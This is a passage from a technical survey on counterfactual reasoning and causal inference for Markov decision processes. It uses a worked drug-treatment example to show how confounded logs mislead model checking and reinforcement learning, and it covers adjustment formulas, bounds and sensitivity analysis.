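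Nearest runs are useful for debugging a model because they show where a counterexample diverges from acceptable behaviour. They work best for deterministic systems, since in a random system the nearest acceptable run may differ only in luck. A nearest policy is useful for repair because it gives the smallest change that brings the failure rate over all future runs below a limit. The search for it doesn't use the recorded run, and for this robot it correctly leaves the policy unchanged, since no policy fails less often. Same-noise methods address whether another decision would have prevented this particular accident.

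Some methods combine the two approaches. *Finding Counterfactually Optimal Action Sequences in Continuous State Spaces* (2023) replays the recorded noise but limits how many actions may differ from the observed ones. Changing one action is enough for the robot in the plane, but the search is NP-hard in general. The minimal robust interventions of Lally and colleagues combine the two approaches in the same way.

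## Models learned from data with hidden causes

All the methods above need transition probabilities that describe what happens when the agent is forced to take an action. A simulator provides these directly, because an engineer can force any action in it. Logs of past behaviour show only how often an outcome followed an action when somebody chose that action for their own reasons.

The logged and forced probabilities agree if the logging policy, the person or system that chose the logged actions, reacted only to the recorded state. They can differ if it also reacted to an unrecorded variable that affects the outcome. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls a process with such a variable a confounded MDP, and notes that evaluating a new policy requires the forced probabilities, not the logged ones.

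### A drug that looks harmful

Suppose half of all patients with a disease have mild cases and half have severe ones. Doctors can tell them apart and give a drug to 80% of the severe cases and 20% of the mild ones. The records contain only the treatment and the outcome.

| Probability of recovery | Drug | No drug |
|---|---|---|
| Mild cases | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Severe cases | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| All patients, in the logs | 0.67 | 0.78 |
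| All patients, if the choice is forced | 0.775 | 0.60 |

The drug helps both groups, but four fifths of the treated patients in the logs are severe cases, so the recovery rate among treated patients is 0.8 · 0.60 + 0.2 · 0.95 = 0.67. Four fifths of the untreated patients are mild cases, so their recovery rate is higher, at 0.2 · 0.30 + 0.8 · 0.90 = 0.78. Under a policy that treats everyone, half the patients are severe cases and half are mild, so the recovery rate is 0.5 · 0.60 + 0.5 · 0.95 = 0.775.

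An engineer who estimates an MDP from these logs and checks P≥0.75 [ F recovered ] wrongly concludes that "never treat" satisfies the property, with an estimated probability of 0.78, and that "always treat" violates it, with 0.67. Reinforcement learning on the same MDP would also produce the "never treat" policy, which cures 60% of patients, whereas the doctors who produced the logs cured 72.5%.

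The estimated MDP is still accurate for the doctors' own policy. The doctors treat half of all patients, so the MDP gives the correct value, 0.5 · 0.67 + 0.5 · 0.78 = 0.725. A model can therefore predict new records from the same doctors perfectly and still give wrong values for every other policy.

The error in the estimated MDP carries over to counterfactuals computed from it. In that MDP, the drug makes recovery less likely, so counterfactual stability implies that it would not have saved an untreated patient who did not recover. The Gumbel-max model gives a probability of exactly 0 that the drug would have saved the patient, and so do the bounds of Lally and colleagues under their two assumptions. If we apply stability to mild and severe cases separately, the drug would have saved about 45% of untreated patients who did not recover. The bounds assume that the logged action depended only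 on the recorded state.

### Why more records do not help

With 50 treated patients, a typical 95% confidence interval for recovery with the drug runs from 0.54 to 0.80, which includes the true value of 0.775. With 5,000, it runs from about 0.66 to 0.68. The interval narrows around the wrong value, so the larger study is more misleading. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Under Confounding* (Venkatesh and Malikopoulos, 2025) calls standard model learning "fundamentally inconsistent" in settings with hidden causes.

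The logs also contain no sign of the problem. They would be identical to the logs of a hospital where doctors tossed a coin to decide who got the drug, and the drug really lowered the recovery rate from 0.78 to 0.67.

In *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026) prove a similar result for MDPs in which hidden variables may affect both actions and outcomes. For any such process, there is another with the same transition probabilities and rewards in the logs but different transition probabilities and rewards when an agent forces the actions. In their example, a manager decides each day whether to order stock, and a hidden operating error affects both the order and the profit. The average logged profit is 0.1 for every combination of stock level and order, so the logged rewards do not favor any policy. But when an agent controls the orders, one policy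 earns 0.82 a day and the opposite policy earns 0.18. The Markov property holds in both the logs and the controlled runs, so testing for it does not distinguish them.

Logs are safe to learn from under a condition that Bareinboim and colleagues call "no unmeasured confounder". The recorded history must include everything the logging policy reacted to, except noise that affects nothing else. A neural network's own logs meet this condition if the model's state includes all the network's inputs, but may not if the engineer simplifies the state. For example, the network might read the exact fuel level while the MDP distinguishes only "low" and "high". The doctors whose treatment decisions were logged in the data for Gross's sepsis model could see far more than its states record, so the model's survival probabilities may also be confounded.

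### Forcing the action

The most dependable remedy is to choose the actions at random or with a known policy. If a coin flip decides who gets the drug, about half of each group are severe cases, and the recovery rates approach 0.775 and 0.60. Bareinboim and colleagues prove that the condition holds whenever the agent itself chooses actions based only on the recorded state. The agent can favor some actions, but it must sometimes try every action the engineer wants to evaluate.

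Experiments can be expensive or unethical. Distinguishing 0.775 from 0.75 with 95% confidence takes roughly 1,100 treated patients. Bareinboim and colleagues cite a median trial cost of $41,117 per patient for drugs that US regulators approved in 2015 and 2016. At that rate, the treated group alone would cost about $45 million. A simulator avoids this cost, but one fitted to the same logs has the same error.

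Starting an experiment from confounded logs can also slow it down. Bareinboim and colleagues simulated the clinic where physicians chose treatments by age. A learning algorithm that began with 5,000 logged patients favoured the worse treatment, and its estimates stayed biased throughout the 10,000 rounds. Without the logs, the same algorithm identified the better treatment after a few rounds.

### Adjusting the logs

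If the records include severity, no experiment is necessary. The engineer can add severity to the state, which also lets a policy use it. If the policy will not be able to see severity, one can average over it instead:

P(recovery | do(drug)) = Σ_z P(recovery | drug, z) · P(z)

Here z is the severity, and P(z) is its share among all patients, not just the treated ones. The result is 0.95 · 0.5 + 0.60 · 0.5 = 0.775. This calculation, called the backdoor adjustment, requires logs of both treated and untreated patients at each level of severity, so it would fail if doctors had treated every severe case. It also requires that no other hidden variable affects both treatment and outcome, which the logs cannot confirm.

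Over several steps, the recorded history must account for every non-causal link between each action and the later outcome. The engineer checks this on a causal graph, a diagram of which variables directly affect which. Some hidden variables are harmless, such as one that affects an action and an intermediate reading but not the outcome.

Adjustment is sometimes possible even if nobody recorded the confounder. Suppose the drug works only by clearing a virus. It does so in 75% of treated patients, and the virus clears by itself in 25% of the others, regardless of severity. The records show who cleared it:

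| Recovery in the logs | Treated | Untreated | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virus cleared | 0.795 | 0.93 | 0.8625 |
| Virus not cleared | 0.295 | 0.73 | 0.5125 |

These figures are consistent with the original example. The last column weights the two groups equally because doctors treated half of all patients, and it gives the effect of clearing the virus in the whole population. Forcing the drug leads to recovery with probability 0.75 · 0.8625 + 0.25 · 0.5125 = 0.775, and withholding it gives 0.60. This *front-door adjustment* gives both true values without data on severity. Its results would be wrong if the drug also worked in some other way, or if severe cases cleared the virus less often.

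Given a causal graph, algorithms can determine in polynomial time whether such a formula exists and return it if it does. Justifying the graph is harder. Another option is to use proxies, recorded variables that carry information about the hidden one. Venkatesh and Malikopoulos use them to recover expected rewards if, roughly speaking, the proxies can distinguish the hidden variable's values.

### Bounds when adjustment is impossible

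Without a usable graph, the logs still limit the answer. Half of all patients received the drug, and 67% of those recovered, so the drug is known to work for 33.5% of the population. Nobody knows how the untreated half would have responded. If the drug would have cured none of them, the forced recovery rate is 0.335, and if it would have cured all of them, it is 0.835. In general,

P(a, y) ≤ P(y | do(a)) ≤ P(a, y) + 1 − P(a)

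where a is the action and y the outcome. For "never treat", the range is 0.39 to 0.89. Both ranges include 0.75, so the check returns "undecided" for both policies, which is at least not wrong. With only two actions, bounds of this kind can never prove that one is better than the other.

The range is narrow for actions that the logging policy usually took. In the clinic, where 80% of patients received treatment 1, the recovery rate under treatment 1 must lie between 0.3 and 0.5, but the range for the rarely used treatment 0 is 0 to 0.8.

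Applying the inequality to every state and action gives an interval MDP, which a model checker can analyse. The ranges widen quickly over time. Suppose doctors choose some treatment 80% of the time, and 90% of the patients who get it remain stable until the next day. If a policy always chose that treatment, the probability of remaining stable would be between 0.72 and 0.92 for one day, and between 0.19 and 0.66 for five days. The construction assumes that the hidden variable at each step is independent of the earlier ones. Severity usually persists from day to day, and when it does, a new policy changes the mix of severe cases in each recorded state, so the intervals may not contain the true values.

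One can narrow the range by assuming a limit on how strongly the hidden variable influenced the logged choices. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this approach, called sensitivity analysis, and *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) gives exact bounds for one version, the marginal sensitivity model. That model assumes that the hidden variable changed the odds of treatment by at most a factor of Λ. In the example, the overall odds are 1 to 1 and the odds for severe cases are 4 to 1, so the true Λ is 4.

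With Λ = 4, the recovery rate for "always treat" lies between 0.42 and 0.79. An engineer who assumed Λ = 1.5 would get a range of 0.59 to 0.73, which excludes the true value, and would still reject "always treat", the better policy. Engineers cannot determine Λ from the logs, so it is more informative to report the values at which each verdict changes. The verdict on "never treat" changes from approved to undecided once Λ exceeds about 1.3, and the verdict on "always treat" changes from rejected to undecided once Λ exceeds about 1.9. If doctors can see how ill their patients are, Λ could easily exceed both values.

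### When the state itself is hidden

In a partially observable model, the records contain only noisy signals of the true state. *Counterfactual Analysis in Dynamic Latent-State Models* (Haugh and Singal, 2022) considers a woman who died of breast cancer after her insurer wrongly refused to pay for scans. A court wants to know how likely she would have been to survive if the insurer had paid. The model has seven hidden states, including healthy, undiagnosed cancer and death, and each step is six months.

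They bound the answer as follows:

1. Sample possible histories of the disease that fit her record.
2. For each history, express her chance of survival with regular scans in terms of unknown couplings between actual and alternative outcomes.
3. Find the couplings that make the average over all histories as low and as high as possible.

The same couplings apply at every step, unlike in the interval MDPs of Lally and colleagues. This makes the optimisation much harder, because the unknowns multiply each other. Solving it for records of ten steps took about two hours, but a reformulation with some approximation handled 100 steps in a few hours.

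In one record, a woman had a clear scan, then no more scans, and died with undiagnosed cancer. Her probability of survival with regular scans was above 0.85 under every compatible causal model, and the estimates spanned about ten percentage points. In another record, doctors found a woman's cancer and began treatment one step before she died. Treated patients die at that point with a probability of only about 0.01, so her cancer was probably aggressive, and the lower bound on her probability of survival with regular scans fell almost to 0. A prediction that ignored the records put the probability of survival at nearly 1 in both cases.

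Counterfactual stability narrowed the first range to about five points. Assuming that earlier detection never makes the disease worse narrowed it to about one. Haugh and Singal prefer to base such assumptions on medical knowledge, because stability can allow outcomes it seems designed to exclude. Suppose the outcomes "bad", "better" and "best" have probabilities 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 without treatment, and 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6 with it. For a patient whose outcome was "better" without treatment, stability permits "bad" with treatment, even though treatment makes "best" more likely and "bad" no more likely.

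The method assumes the model's probabilities are known, so confounding in the data behind them would affect its results. It also addresses only the final state, whereas a temporal-logic requirement can concern the whole run, for instance that a cancer never goes undetected for more than a year. Adding a record of progress through the formula to the hidden state could in principle turn a requirement with a deadline into a question about the final state, but it would make the optimisation problem larger.

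PCFTL does not cover this setting as it stands, because its formulas are true or false of an observed path of states. When states are hidden, many paths fit the same record, and a formula may be true of some and false of others, so the semantics would have to average over them. The counterfactual replay would also have to generate new signals, because the replacement policy reacts to those and not to the state. For a given policy with finite memory and a fixed causal model, the result is still a Markov chain. Searching over all policies is harder. PHL and HyperPCTL are undecidable because of a problem of this kind, which asks for a policy that must choose its actions without seeing the state.
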